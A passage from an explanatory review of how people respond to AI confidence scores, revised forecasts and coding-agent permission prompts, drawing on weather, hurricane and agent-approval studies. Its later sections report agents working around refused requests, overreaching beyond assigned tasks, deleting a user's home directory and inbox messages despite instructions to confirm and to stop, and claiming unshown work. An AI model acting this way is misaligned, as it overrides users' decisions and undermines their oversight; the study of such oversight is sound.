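| 90% and 70% (underconfident) | Halts everything | 9.0 |

The overconfident scores leave her worse off than no scores, but they still rank the outputs correctly. If she learned that "95%" really means 82%, she could halt that half and bring her loss back down to 5.1. Someone who has used a system for months may manage this, but a newcomer will probably take the numbers literally.

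Overconfident scores do more damage when the reviewer could have waited for a check. Suppose the AI marks an output "98% sure", although outputs like it are faulty 10% of the time. The reviewer can wait for the check described earlier, which flags 80% of faults and 10% of sound outputs, but the delay loses 1 unit. At the 2% fault rate implied by the score, the check is worth only 0.6, less than the delay loses, so she approves at once. At the true rate the check is worth 6.1, and waiting would have cut her expected loss from 10 to 3.9, including the delay. She reasoned correctly from the score, but its error led her to approve too early.

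It takes time for a reviewer to learn that a confidence score is wrong. Suppose she checks 50 outputs marked "98% sure" and decides to distrust the score if at least four are faulty. If the score is accurate, she will wrongly reject it about 2% of the time. If the real fault rate is 10%, she will discover the problem only 75% of the time. These figures hold only if she finds out about every fault, which is unlikely if nobody looks closely at outputs after approval.

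Any procedure that spends less time on high-confidence outputs depends on the AI's confidence being well calibrated. Rastogi and colleagues adjusted people's time according to the AI's confidence. If an AI were confidently wrong, a rule that gave its confident answers the least time would rush people through the cases that needed attention.

Padilla and colleagues note that people attach widely different probabilities to the same verbal hedge, depending on the person and the context. One reviewer might take "probably safe" to mean 95% and approve, while another takes it to mean 80% and halts, even if they agree about everything else. Padilla and colleagues also describe a study of statements about UK unemployment figures, in which a vague warning that the true number might be higher or lower reduced trust more than a numerical range did.

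The alpaca experiments suggest that people can respond sensibly to verbal labels, but the instructions also explained that forecasters had less confidence in some forecasts because they covered a remote area and lacked information. A language model can write "I'm not certain" without giving such a reason, and if it adds the phrase to every answer, the phrase no longer helps people tell good answers from bad ones. With a more specific hedge, such as "I haven't checked whether this machine must keep audit records", the administrator with the full disk would know what to look up, however likely she thought such a requirement was.

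### Why an AI draft is not a growing sample

The good results on early stopping depend on the records seen so far resembling those still to come, and on the viewer wanting an average or total that each record affects only a little. Progressive charts meet both conditions, but most staged AI outputs fail to meet at least one.

A streamed answer arrives in a fixed order, so its first fifth may contain the main recommendation but not the exceptions. Partial results from a database that reads one region's sales first can be unrepresentative in the same way. The administrator who ran the third line of an answer had no random sample from which to estimate the contents of the tenth.

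A code reviewer is usually looking for a fault that may be in just one place. If she has read a random 18% of the lines, she has an 18% chance of having seen a fault confined to a single line, even if her impression of the code's average quality is accurate. Assor and colleagues processed all their patients' records instead of a sample for the same reason. They found treatment sequences shared by about 3,000 people in databases of millions. In a database of 10 million, a random sample of 20,000 would include about six of those people.

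The nurse's hourly score is closer to a progressive chart, since each version replaces the last. But the patient may get better or worse between scores, while the sales total that the chart estimates stays the same. A change in the score can therefore mean that the earlier estimate was poor or that the patient's condition has changed. Waiting for the score to settle would be a mistake if it is changing because the patient is deteriorating.

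Asking a language model the same question several times produces something like a random sample. A reviewer could compare ten drafts side by side, like the frames of an animated plot, and see where they disagree. As the number of drafts grows, the share that give a particular answer approaches the model's probability of giving it. If a model consistently makes the same mistake, nearly every draft will contain it, so agreement alone is not a reason to approve the output.

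## How do people respond when a forecast is revised?

People mostly treat a revised forecast as a replacement for the old one. They also seem to take the change as a sign of uncertainty, and some act more cautiously because of it. It is harder to say whether revisions reduce trust in a forecast, because two studies by the same researchers point in opposite directions. Most of this research concerns weather forecasts, which are updated estimates like the nurse's hourly risk scores, so the findings are more relevant to her than to a developer approving an agent's commands.

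Forecasters sometimes avoid revising a forecast because they fear the change will confuse people. On a Wednesday in October 2016, forecasters warned western Washington that destructive winds would arrive that Saturday. By late Friday the chance of an extreme storm was falling, but they did not immediately downgrade the public forecast. Saturday was only windy, and critics around the country called the forecast a gross exaggeration. Burgeno and Joslyn (2020), in *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust*, cite this as a case in which forecasters tried to preserve trust and may have lost it as a result. A hospital that smoothed its hourly scores to avoid confusing nurses would take the same risk.

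### Closing schools for snow

Burgeno and Joslyn asked students to advise schools on whether to close on Wednesday because of snow. The students saw one forecast on Monday and another on Tuesday. After each one they estimated the snowfall and rated their trust in the forecast. Then they made their decision, learned how much snow had fallen, and rated their trust again.

The penalty for closing a school was 2 points. Staying open carried no penalty unless six or more inches of snow fell, in which case the penalty was 6 points. If the chance of that much snow is p, staying open loses 6p points on average, so closing is better when p is above one third. For example, staying open loses an average of 1.8 points at 30% and 2.4 points at 40%, compared with 2 points for closing.

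Closing can therefore be right even when heavy snow is unlikely. The instructions obscured this, because students were supposed to advise closing if they expected six inches or more. A student who took that literally would advise keeping a school open when the chance of that much snow was 40%.

In the 2020 study's three experiments, 692 students made 24 decisions each. A pair of forecasts was inconsistent if Monday's differed from Tuesday's, and inaccurate if Tuesday's differed from the actual snowfall. The table shows how much each problem lowered trust after the outcome, on a six-point scale. All the drops were statistically reliable.

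| Experiment | Drop in trust from inconsistency | Drop in trust from inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.14 | 0.42 |
| Second | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| Third | 0.35 | 0.45 |

Inaccuracy did more harm than revision in every experiment, but the gap was much smaller in the third. In the first two, every inaccurate forecast fell on the wrong side of the six-inch line and pointed to the wrong decision, while only half the revisions crossed that line. In the third, every revision crossed it too. Much of the difference between inaccuracy and revision may therefore come from how much each affected the decision. The third comparison was also flawed, because Monday's forecast had been right in half the inaccurate cases.

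Burgeno and Joslyn conclude that forecasters should not sacrifice accuracy for consistency. As evidence, they compare revised forecasts that proved right with unrevised ones that proved wrong. Participants trusted the revised forecasts more in the first two experiments, but in the third the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

That comparison also overstates the case for revising, because on Tuesday a forecaster doesn't know which forecast will prove right. Suppose the old forecast has a 25% chance of being right and the new one 50%. With the average ratings from the third experiment, keeping the old forecast gives an expected rating of 0.25 × 3.70 + 0.75 × 3.11 = 3.26, while revising gives 0.50 × 3.21 + 0.50 × 2.89 = 3.05. With the ratings from the first experiment, both choices give 3.08.

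Judging by these figures, trust in a single forecast is a poor reason to revise it. Trust over a whole winter may be a better reason, since Burgeno and Joslyn cite research in which distrust lasted long after a forecaster's accuracy had improved. The simplest reason to revise is that people can make better decisions with more accurate forecasts.

The students relied mostly on the newer forecast. For each additional inch in Tuesday's forecast, they raised their own estimate by about 0.8 inches, compared with 0.04 to 0.13 inches for each additional inch in Monday's. In a later experiment from the same laboratory, however, people gave equal weight to two forecasts that arrived together from different sources. A reviewer may therefore average the estimates of two AI systems but treat a second estimate from the same system as a correction.

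### Are people more cautious after a revision?

In the second experiment, when Tuesday's forecast was 4 inches, students closed 23% of schools if Monday's forecast had been different and 9% if it had been the same. When Tuesday's was 7 inches, they closed 91% if Monday's had been different and 95% if it had been the same. This pattern looks more like uncertainty, which makes both choices less extreme, than the greater caution Burgeno and Joslyn describe. Above the six-inch line, students were slightly less cautious after a changed forecast.

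Students may instead have closed more schools because they remembered a higher forecast, without thinking about uncertainty. Half the revised forecasts of 4 inches had been 6 inches on Monday, and the other half had been 2. Comparing closures after a forecast of 6 inches with closures after a forecast of 2 would help separate these explanations. Still, in the first experiment students gave a slightly wider range of snowfall that would not surprise them when the forecasts differed (3.5 inches instead of 3.4), so they did seem to notice some uncertainty.

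Burgeno and Joslyn suggest that people may tolerate inconsistent advice less well than inconsistent forecasts. They mention research on Hurricane Katrina, when conflicting evacuation orders led some African American residents of New Orleans to take the storm less seriously and stay. If they are right, a nurse might cope well with a score that rises from 50 to 70 but lose patience with software that switches between "alert" and "dismiss".

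### Why trust rose in the later study

Burgeno and Joslyn (2023), in *The Impact of Forecast Inconsistency and Probabilistic Forecasts on Users’ Trust*, repeated the task with more realistic forecasts. They took the forecasts, with small changes, from records of a snowstorm that hit the eastern United States in February 2017. They analysed the answers of 398 students, who each made 130 decisions. Half the students also saw the chance of six or more inches of snow.

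This time, inconsistency slightly raised trust. Each additional inch between the two forecasts lowered the odds of a worse trust rating by about 7%. Each inch of error in Tuesday's forecast raised those odds by 15%, so inaccuracy still reduced trust. The studies differed in several ways that could explain the reversal.

| | 2020 study | 2023 study |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | Invented | Mostly from a real storm |
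| Size of revisions | 1 or 2 inches | 1 to 8 inches, average 2.9 |
| Revisions that crossed the six-inch line | At least 50% | 31% |
| Revisions that were upward | 50% | 61% |

Burgeno and Joslyn suggest that a revision may do less harm when it doesn't change the decision, which would fit the 2020 results. Trust fell the most in the third experiment, where every revision crossed the decision threshold.

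They also suggest that the direction of the revisions may have mattered. In 72% of the cases where the forecast rose, even more snow fell than the second forecast predicted. Students may have expected the rise to continue and trusted the forecasts more when it did. But this can't be the whole explanation, because inconsistency also raised trust before students learned the outcome. Students might have learned from earlier cases that rising forecasts tended to come true.

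A third suggestion is that a large revision works like a statement of uncertainty. Each additional inch between the forecasts widened the range of snowfall that students thought possible by 0.62 inches. If students already expect a forecast to be unreliable, a miss may seem less of a failure. This explanation fits the finding that inconsistency raised trust most when Tuesday's forecast was more than three inches off.

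Larger revisions also tended to come with heavier snow and a higher chance of passing six inches, which may have made the decisions easier. Because students rated how far they trusted the forecast to help them decide, easier decisions could explain some of the extra trust. An experiment could test these explanations by keeping the final forecasts the same and varying the size, direction and importance of the revisions.

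Inconsistency between the forecasts also improved decisions slightly, but the reason may not apply elsewhere. About 65% of the students' mistakes were failures to close schools when closing had the lower expected loss, so it helped that each additional inch between the forecasts raised the odds of closing by 44%. Some of those failures may have come from the instruction to close only if they expected six inches. In a hospital where nurses already pass on too many false alerts, the same push towards caution could make decisions worse.

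### What the probabilities added

The stated probabilities helped students respond more selectively. For students who saw them, the odds of closing were 44 times as high when the chance of heavy snow was above one third as when it was below. For those who saw only the predicted snowfall, the odds were 23 times as high. Students who saw a probability such as "30%" could compare it directly with one third, without having to guess the chance of six inches from a forecast of "4 inches."

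Probabilities had a small average benefit of about 0.06 points per decision in the researchers' statistical model, compared with the 2 points lost by closing a school. They also raised average trust from 3.82 to 3.99 out of 6 and made errors less damaging to trust.

These probabilities were unusually helpful because they gave the chance of the exact event that mattered, and Burgeno and Joslyn had adjusted some of them to match how often it happened. In the first 2020 experiment, the probabilities ranged from 30% to 60%, but heavy snow fell half the time regardless of the forecast. Showing the probabilities made no detectable difference.

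### Does 30% feel different after 20% than after 40%?

Maglio and Polman told 76 people on a university campus that scientists saw a 30% chance of climate change driving barn swallows to extinction by 2050. Some heard that the estimate had risen from 20%, some that it had fallen from 40%, and the rest that it hadn't changed. Collins reports in *How Changing Predictions Affect Our Decision-Making* that extinction felt 11% closer after a rise than after no change, and 36% closer than after a fall. The fall therefore had the larger effect, making extinction feel about 18% less close than no change did.

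Feeling that an event is close differs from thinking it more likely, but the researchers also found that revised forecasts affected choices. At a farmers' market, people who heard that the chance of a defect in an expensive wine had risen slightly were more likely to choose a cheaper, lower-quality one.

If a forecaster has already used all the available information, people should treat her 30% forecast the same way whether she last revised it up or down. Her future revisions must average out to zero, because if she expected to raise her estimate tomorrow, she would have reason to raise it today.

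Real forecasters may revise too slowly, though, in which case one rise is a reason to expect another. The snow forecasts of 2017 are not good evidence that rising forecasts usually keep rising. Most of the rising ones were still too low, but they all concerned one storm, and a single mistake about its strength could have affected the forecasts for many towns at once.

The school-closure experiments provide little evidence that people extended the trend in their own estimates. In the two 2020 experiments where this could be checked, only 4% to 12% of estimates went beyond Tuesday's forecast in the direction of the revision. Students closed 78% of schools after the forecast rose and about 40% after it fell, but the forecasts that had risen were also higher on Tuesday. The direction of a revision may affect how urgent an event feels without changing how likely people think it is.

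A rising score means more than a steady one if the model uses only the latest measurements, because the trend then gives the nurse new information. The trend adds nothing if the model already accounts for the patient's recent changes.

### Paying for another forecast

Students in the school-closure experiments had to see both forecasts before deciding, so their answers don't show when people would choose to stop. In *Effects of Forecast Order, Cost, and Risk on Decision Making*, Matzen, Stites and colleagues gave that choice to 192 online workers, who played grid operators deciding whether to shut off power because strong winds might bring down a line and start a fire. Shutting it off had a small cost, while leaving it on had a larger one if the wind passed 50 miles per hour.

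Each of the 34 cases began with a graph of one wind forecast. The worker could add up to 19 more, one at a time, with a half-second delay before each. These were alternative predictions for the same hour, not revisions over time, so a new line on the graph did not replace the earlier ones. Extra forecasts were free for some workers and cost others one cent each.

When extra forecasts were free, people usually looked at five or six in total, and at more when the outcome was uncertain. When they had to pay, they were much more likely to decide from the first forecast alone. Matzen and colleagues sometimes showed the highest or lowest of the 20 forecasts first, and people who stopped there made worse decisions. The order did not affect the decisions of people who could look for free.

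The experiment's design made stopping early risky. The number of forecasts above 50 miles per hour varied from none to all 20. A worker who saw the highest forecast first would see dangerous wind even if the other 19 were safe, and a worker who saw the lowest first would see safe wind even if the other 19 were dangerous. For either worker, the first forecast fell on the same side of 50 miles per hour in six of the seven kinds of case, and one cent was enough to stop many people from discovering this.

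Deciding quickly may still have been sensible for the workers, who earned $2.50 and a bonus for about ten minutes' work. Matzen and colleagues warn that the workers' incentives were vastly different from those of a real operator, for whom a fire would matter far more than a few cents. The narrower lesson for staged review is that if extra evidence takes money or effort to get, many people will see only what comes first, so a misleading first result can do more harm.

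### Two hurricanes with the same probability

Someone deciding whether to evacuate a coast has a further reason not to wait, because people need time to leave. In *Information Forecasting for Hurricane Preparation*, Regnier and Harr use two storms to show that the decision depends on how much the forecast is likely to improve, as well as on the current probability. One storm threatens Miami and the other Norfolk, Virginia. Each is 36 hours away and has a 30% chance of bringing hurricane-force winds to the city. Over the next 12 hours, forecasts will probably not improve much for Miami but will improve dramatically for Norfolk. An official might therefore order an evacuation at once in Miami but wait 12 hours in Norfolk.

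Suppose that evacuating a city now causes a loss of 20 units, a rushed evacuation 12 hours from now causes a loss of 30, and a hurricane that hits an unevacuated city causes a loss of 100. An official who considers only the current forecast would evacuate both cities, because the average loss is 30 from staying put and 20 from evacuating now.

Suppose the next Norfolk forecast has a one-in-three chance of being 80% and a two-in-three chance of being 5%, which average out to today's 30%. At 80% the official would order the rushed evacuation and lose 30. At 5% she would stay put and lose 5 on average. Waiting therefore loses about 13 on average, less than evacuating now.

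Suppose the next forecast for Miami is equally likely to be 25% or 35%. At 25% she would stay put and lose 25 on average, and at 35% she would evacuate in a rush and lose 30. Waiting therefore loses 27.5 on average, so she should evacuate now.

Regnier and Harr estimated how forecasts improve by simulating 10,000 storms with a model based on 53 years of hurricane tracks. For each city, they set a warning threshold that would catch 90% of the storms that hit it, then counted the false alarms. With 24 hours' notice, the share of threatening storms that would cause a false alarm was 36% in Norfolk and 48% in Miami. Beyond about 40 hours, the amount of notice made little difference. A city that cut its preparation time from 60 hours to 50 would gain little accuracy, while New Orleans would gain a good deal of accuracy by cutting its time from 24 hours to 18.

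Planning for future forecasts may reduce losses only modestly. *A Dynamic Decision Model Applied to Hurricane Landfall* (2006) compares officials who planned for future forecasts with officials who looked only at the current one. In examples for Norfolk and Galveston, planning ahead reduced expected losses by up to 8%. The storm model was deliberately simple, and the savings depend on how much harm false alarms and delays do in each place.

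A nurse faces a similar choice when a patient's score is borderline, and the score itself doesn't show whether it is worth waiting for the next one. If a laboratory result is due in half an hour, the next score may be much more informative, and waiting could be worthwhile. If nothing new is due, the next score will probably be about the same, and the patient will have lost an hour.

### How to judge a series of revisions

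A forecaster may change her mind often because she forecasts poorly or because the news is surprising. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) offers a way to distinguish the two without knowing what the news was. It is based on the idea that someone who revises rationally should, on average, become more certain in proportion to how much she changes her mind.

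The test compares how much forecasts move with how much their uncertainty falls. The uncertainty of a probability p is p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. Movement is the sum of the squared changes from one forecast to the next. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. If every case ends with a known outcome, average movement should therefore equal average initial uncertainty.

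Two coin tosses show why. Before the first toss, the chance of two heads is 25%, so uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 3/16. If the first toss is heads, the chance rises to 50%, and the second toss moves it to 0% or 100%, so movement is 0.25² + 0.5² = 5/16. If the first toss is tails, the chance drops to zero and stays there, so movement is 0.25² = 1/16. Heads and tails are equally likely, so average movement is 3/16, the same as the initial uncertainty.

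In the general proof, a revision from p to q has movement (q − p)² and reduces uncertainty by p(1 − p) − q(1 − q). Subtracting the second quantity from the first gives (2p − 1)(p − q). A rational forecaster's next forecast equals her current one on average, so p − q averages zero, and so does the difference between movement and uncertainty reduction.

Suppose an AI estimates the chance that a patient will deteriorate at 0.5, then 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9, and the patient does deteriorate, so the final value is 1.0. Movement, the sum of the squared changes, is 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.35, compared with an initial uncertainty of 0.25. That is 0.10 more than a rational forecaster would average, but one case can't show that the AI revises badly, because even a perfect forecaster sometimes gets good news followed by bad. According to Augenblick and Rabin, a rational forecaster who starts from 0.5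 has at most a 5% chance of movement above 2.07, and their simulations suggest that the true cutoff is about 1.31. An average of 0.35 over several hundred separate cases would be much harder to explain by chance.

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 people who had forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Their forecasts moved 20% more than they should have. People who revised too much in the first half of a year also tended to do so in the second, especially if they forecast often, so this seems to be a lasting habit. However, the organisers did not pay them for accuracy, and people with more at stake might revise more carefully.

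Software can fail the test too. An algorithm's estimates of each baseball team's chance of winning, updated after every play, moved about 7% less than they should have. Prices on a sports betting market, which Augenblick and Rabin treated as probabilities, moved about 5% too much.

Too much movement may mean that a forecaster overreacts to news or forgets what she knew before, while too little may mean that she underreacts or clings to her first opinion. The test doesn't show which explanation is right in either case, and it can miss serious faults. A system that gave every patient a 50% chance until the outcome was known would pass, with a movement of exactly 0.25, but it would be useless to a nurse.

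The test also works only on actual probabilities. It would not work directly on Stanford's patient scores, where a score of 65 does not mean a 65% chance. It also would not work on snowfall forecasts in inches, because a forecast can swing by several inches many times for good reason if the possible totals vary widely enough.

Atanasov and colleagues found in *Small Steps to Accuracy* (2020) that the most accurate forecasters in a four-year tournament made frequent, small updates, while less skilled forecasters tended to repeat their first judgment or make rare, large changes. This doesn't show that copying the habit makes anyone more accurate, since people who update often may follow the news more closely. Someone who reads one important report and spreads her revision over ten days would also make frequent, small updates, but her first nine forecasts would not fully reflect what she had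 read.

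## What happens when a reviewer must approve many steps in a row?

A developer who follows an agent may have to decide about every command, whereas someone who follows a forecast makes one decision, however often forecasters revise it. As mentioned earlier, developers approve nearly all of these commands, and most of Anthropic's paid testers approved even a clearly dangerous one. The testers caught fewer such commands late in a session, but they missed most of them even early on, so tiredness seems to explain only a small part of the problem.

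### How permission requests pile up

In a coding agent, the language model proposes a step, such as reading a file or running a shell command (a typed instruction to the computer). The harness, a program around the model, runs the step, refuses it or asks the user. The model receives the result and proposes the next step. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* notes that one session may contain hundreds of these rounds.

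The number of rounds that produce a prompt depends on the harness. Three of the six coding agents that the paper compares ask before changing a file in the project. Most compare the text of a shell command with a list of patterns. Some also run commands in a sandbox, which restricts the files the commands can reach. If a command fails there, the harness may ask whether to run it again without the sandbox.

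Refusing a request can also lead to more requests, because agents usually look for another way to do the same thing. One developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests. The agent then stopped asking and carried on with the task, and the developer couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the refusals.

For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from open-source developers who chose to publish their logs. On average, a session contained about 13 instructions from the developer and 111 steps by the agent. More than 45% of the steps were shell commands, or about 50 per session. Many steps need no permission, so developers probably saw far fewer than 111 prompts per session, but a developer who runs several sessions a day can still face many approvals.

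Users reduce the number of approval prompts by writing rules that let whole classes of commands run without one. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written such a rule. Many of the rules allowed any Python or Node script, which can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. The company's 97% approval rate therefore leaves out the commands that users trusted most or were most tired of approving.

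### One dangerous command among routine prompts

In Anthropic's tester study, a dangerous command replaced a routine prompt partway through each session, and it would not have run even if the tester approved it. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour mattered. The study had 1,053 testers, so the margin of error for the 13.6% catch rate is about two percentage points.

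Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Approval fatigue could explain the drop, but so could differences between the two groups of testers, since each tester saw only one dangerous command. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized the command's position. Even if it did, only people who had answered at least 50 prompts could be in the later group, and people who approve without reading reach that number sooner. The later group may therefore have been less careful from the start. Anthropic doesn't report that group's size either. If it contained 100 testers, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 2% to 11%, still below the early rate.

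One obvious danger per person also gives little idea of how people handle subtler faults.

Auto mode, the automated check that Anthropic was promoting with this study, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers blocked 6 of the 116 that it let through, so requiring approval from both would have raised the catch rate by about half a percentage point. A careful reviewer might add more than these testers did. In an earlier article, Anthropic reported that auto mode missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, and called the product arguably a regression for people who carefully check every action.

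Anthropic also compared manually approved and auto mode sessions, using real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded them for serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. It found such harm in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. However, sessions were not randomly assigned to the two modes, and some users may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions, so it doesn't show how often either mode leads to harm overall.

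### Why people reject plans but approve commands

Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests. An earlier Anthropic article put the approval rate for permission requests at 93%, so refusals may have fallen from 7% to 3%, though the mix of requests may also have changed.

These rejection rates don't show that people review plans well and commands badly, because they don't measure the share of faulty steps that reviewers catch. Suppose 20 of 100 plans are faulty and a developer rejects 39. She may have rejected all 20 faulty plans and 19 sound ones, or 39 sound plans and no faulty ones, so she could have caught anywhere from 0% to 100% of the faulty plans. She may also reject a sound plan because reading it made her realise that she wanted something else, which is less likely to happen with a request to run the tests.

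The contrast does show that the same users are willing to say no. Baumann and colleagues found something similar in Claude Code sessions, where developers corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of their prompts. A language model labelled these responses, so the figure is approximate. Developers seem to object often when they can compare what the agent offers with what they wanted, which they can do with a plan or finished work but often can't do with a line of shell code.

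Reviewing a plan can also prevent a mistake before dozens of commands depend on it, but it can't reveal every kind of mistake. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyses 290 public reports of agents misusing files. The agent pursued the wrong goal in 76 of them, went beyond the task in 50 and used a tool incorrectly in 27. A developer reviewing the plans might have spotted many of the wrong goals, but not the incorrect command in another case, where an agent tried to delete a file named "~". The agent deleted the user's home directory instead, because "~" is also shorthand for that directory.

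### Everyday requests in plain language

People caught far more in an experiment about ordinary errands. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervise an assistant through a simulated day. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks, and the other seven were overreach, actions that went beyond those tasks, such as buying travel insurance, deleting an old timesheet or reading private messages.

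One group of 34 people had to approve or deny every action. They approved 96 of 238 overreaching actions (40.3%). They blocked only about 6% of the necessary actions, so they weren't simply refusing everything.

| | Anthropic | Yan, group asked about every action |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,053 paid testers | 34 people without software backgrounds |
| Main task | Coding | Deciding what the assistant may do |
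| Requests per person | More than 50 for some | 18 |
| Unwanted requests | 1 dangerous command | 7 overreaching actions |
| Wording | The command itself | A plain description |
| Catch rate | 13.6% | About 60% |
| False-halt rate | Not reported | About 6% |

Any of these differences could have raised the catch rate. More than a third of the assistant's requests were unwanted, so people had good reason to stay alert. They had also just answered eight questions about what an assistant should do on its own, several of which described the same kinds of overreach. Answering requests was their only task, while the coding testers had other work to do.

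The two experiments also differed in what counted as a fault. In one, it was a clearly dangerous command, which nobody needs. In the other, it was overreach, which included an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight. Many people might welcome that call, and 88% of the group approved it. Without it, the share of overreach they blocked rises to 68%. Some of the remaining approvals may also have been deliberate.

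A second group in Yan's experiment wrote standing rules before the day began. For each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, they chose "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most decisions still came to them as prompts. They approved 67% (133 of 199) of the overreaching actions they were asked about.

That figure isn't directly comparable with the first group's 40%. People with rules saw a prompt only if they had chosen "ask". Those who objected most strongly could choose "never", and their refusals then didn't count in the approval rate. But this selection can't explain the whole gap. The rules settled 46 of the group's 245 overreaching actions without a prompt. Even if people had refused all 46, they would have approved 133 of 245, or 54%.

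Recruitment created another problem. Yan first assigned people to groups at random, then recruited more people only for the group with rules. Without these later recruits, that group still blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than people who were asked about everything, but it had only 16 members, compared with 34 and 44 in the other groups. If everyone had an equal chance of being assigned to each group, a split this uneven would happen about 1 time in 600. The analysis included only people who finished, so some may have quit the version with rules, and those who stayed may have been more easygoing.

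### Approving under delivery pressure

*Let the Agent Do It?* reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115. One interviewee described having three hours to deliver some work and said, "I'm not going to read anything." They planned to let the agent write, test and ship the code. Another often approved requests without much thought because they were rushing to finish something.

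The survey doesn't show how common this is. In it, 42% of respondents said they sometimes cut short or skip reading an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. The question didn't separate these causes, and it covered the agent's reasoning rather than its permission requests.

Of the 107 people who answered questions about permission requests, 48% said they read them carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. Far more (77%) said they look more closely at requests to write or delete files or gain extra privileges. These answers are hard to reconcile with the testers' 13.6% catch rate for clearly dangerous commands. The testers may have been less careful than working developers, or developers may overestimate how carefully they read. The survey recruited volunteers through professional networks and social media, and they may care more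 about permissions than most.

It makes sense for reviewers with limited time to look harder at risky requests, but they have to notice which ones are risky. About a third of respondents focus on the file that a request names, and a quarter on the command or title. A reviewer who uses the title to decide whether to read further can easily miss a dangerous command with a routine-sounding title.

### Fatigue, habit, trust or unclear prompts?

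A reviewer may approve too readily because she is tired, because clicking has become a habit, because she has learned from experience to trust the agent, or because the prompts don't show what a command will do. The cause matters because a break would help a tired reviewer but not one whose prompts lack that information.

Tiredness accounts for few of the misses in the tester study. If testers had blocked 17% of dangerous commands throughout, they would have missed about 874 instead of 910, so the decline within sessions added only about 36 misses.

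In Yan's third group, a model handled eight routine actions and left participants ten decisions, including all seven about overreach. They approved 46% of the overreaching actions, a slightly higher share than people who answered all 18 requests. Fewer prompts apparently didn't make people more careful, although 18 short questions may be too few to tire anyone.

Habit from earlier sessions could explain why testers missed so much even early on. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 34% of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. One interviewee kept seeing similar requests and eventually "stopped caring". The paper compares this to habituation, the loss of attention researchers have found when people repeatedly see the same security warning. In the survey, 64% said they check unexpected requests more closely, but a person who has stopped reading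 won't notice that a request is unexpected. Anthropic doesn't report how much its testers had used coding agents before, so it is unclear how much of a habit they already had.

After many safe requests, it may be reasonable to approve more without reading them, depending on how often requests are faulty. Suppose reading a request takes ten seconds and always reveals any fault, and a fault would destroy five hours of work. If one request in 1,000 is faulty, reading saves an average of 18 seconds per request, which is more than it takes. If one in 10,000 is faulty, reading saves less than two seconds, which is less than it takes. A developer can't tell which rate she faces from 300 safe requests in a row, because the probability of such a run is 74% at the higher rate and 97% at the lower. She may also have missed some faults and counted those requests as safe.

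Although a good record can justify not reading a request, it can't justify approving a clearly dangerous one after reading it. Most testers who approved the command therefore probably didn't read it, didn't recognise the danger, or didn't care because it was only a test.

Unclear prompts are a likely cause of some real incidents. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* identifies uninformative approval requests as a factor in 31 of its 290 reports. In one example, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, requested approval to replace a single word in a file. The prompt showed a dense line of shell code that checked for the file, edited it and searched it, without plainly stating what would change.

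Automatic approval was a factor in far more reports (80), and a clearer prompt can't help someone who never sees it. The reports aren't a random sample, so these counts don't show how common either problem is among users. Plain wording may have helped Yan's participants, but they still approved many unwanted actions. Unclear prompts alone also can't explain why testers caught fewer dangerous commands after 50 prompts, unless the later commands were harder to recognise.

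### When people interrupt a running agent

A developer who stops approving individual steps can still watch the agent and interrupt it. Experienced users seem to work this way more often. According to Anthropic data in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5% of work steps to 9%.

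Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy: experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but people who had bad experiences may have quit before their 750th session, which would make the remaining users look more trusting. Habit and trust could both produce a change over hundreds of sessions, but tiredness is a poor explanation because people rest between sessions.

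Baumann and colleagues found a similar rate of interruption in their logs. Developers interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, a turn being everything the agent does in response to one instruction. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3%. Half of all turns lasted no more than about 20 seconds, and nine in ten took less than 90 seconds. Developers often had little time to interrupt, which may be one reason they pushed back much more often after a turn than during it. These were early adopters who had agreed to publish their sessions, so other developers may behave differently.

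Less is known about what prompts people to step in. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 69% of respondents said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents, and 70% said they watch more closely when work is important or risky. One interviewee steps in when an agent claims to have done something but doesn't show the changes. About a third of respondents watch less closely once an agent has proved reliable, so they may be paying the least attention when a fault appears after a long run of good work.

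As with rejected plans, a count of interruptions doesn't show how many faults people caught. A developer may stop an agent because it is about to delete the wrong folder or because she forgot to mention something. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) measures how many steps people take themselves for each step by the agent, and whether the agent resumes afterwards. These measures distinguish a brief correction from a person taking over the task, but they don't show whether either was necessary.

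An interruption can also come too late or fail. Yan describes a safety researcher who had told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines incidents and demonstrated attacks. Users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the cases where their awareness was known, but they couldn't fully recover what they had lost in 40% of the cases where the outcome for the data was known.

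## Does making reviewers wait or think first improve their decisions?

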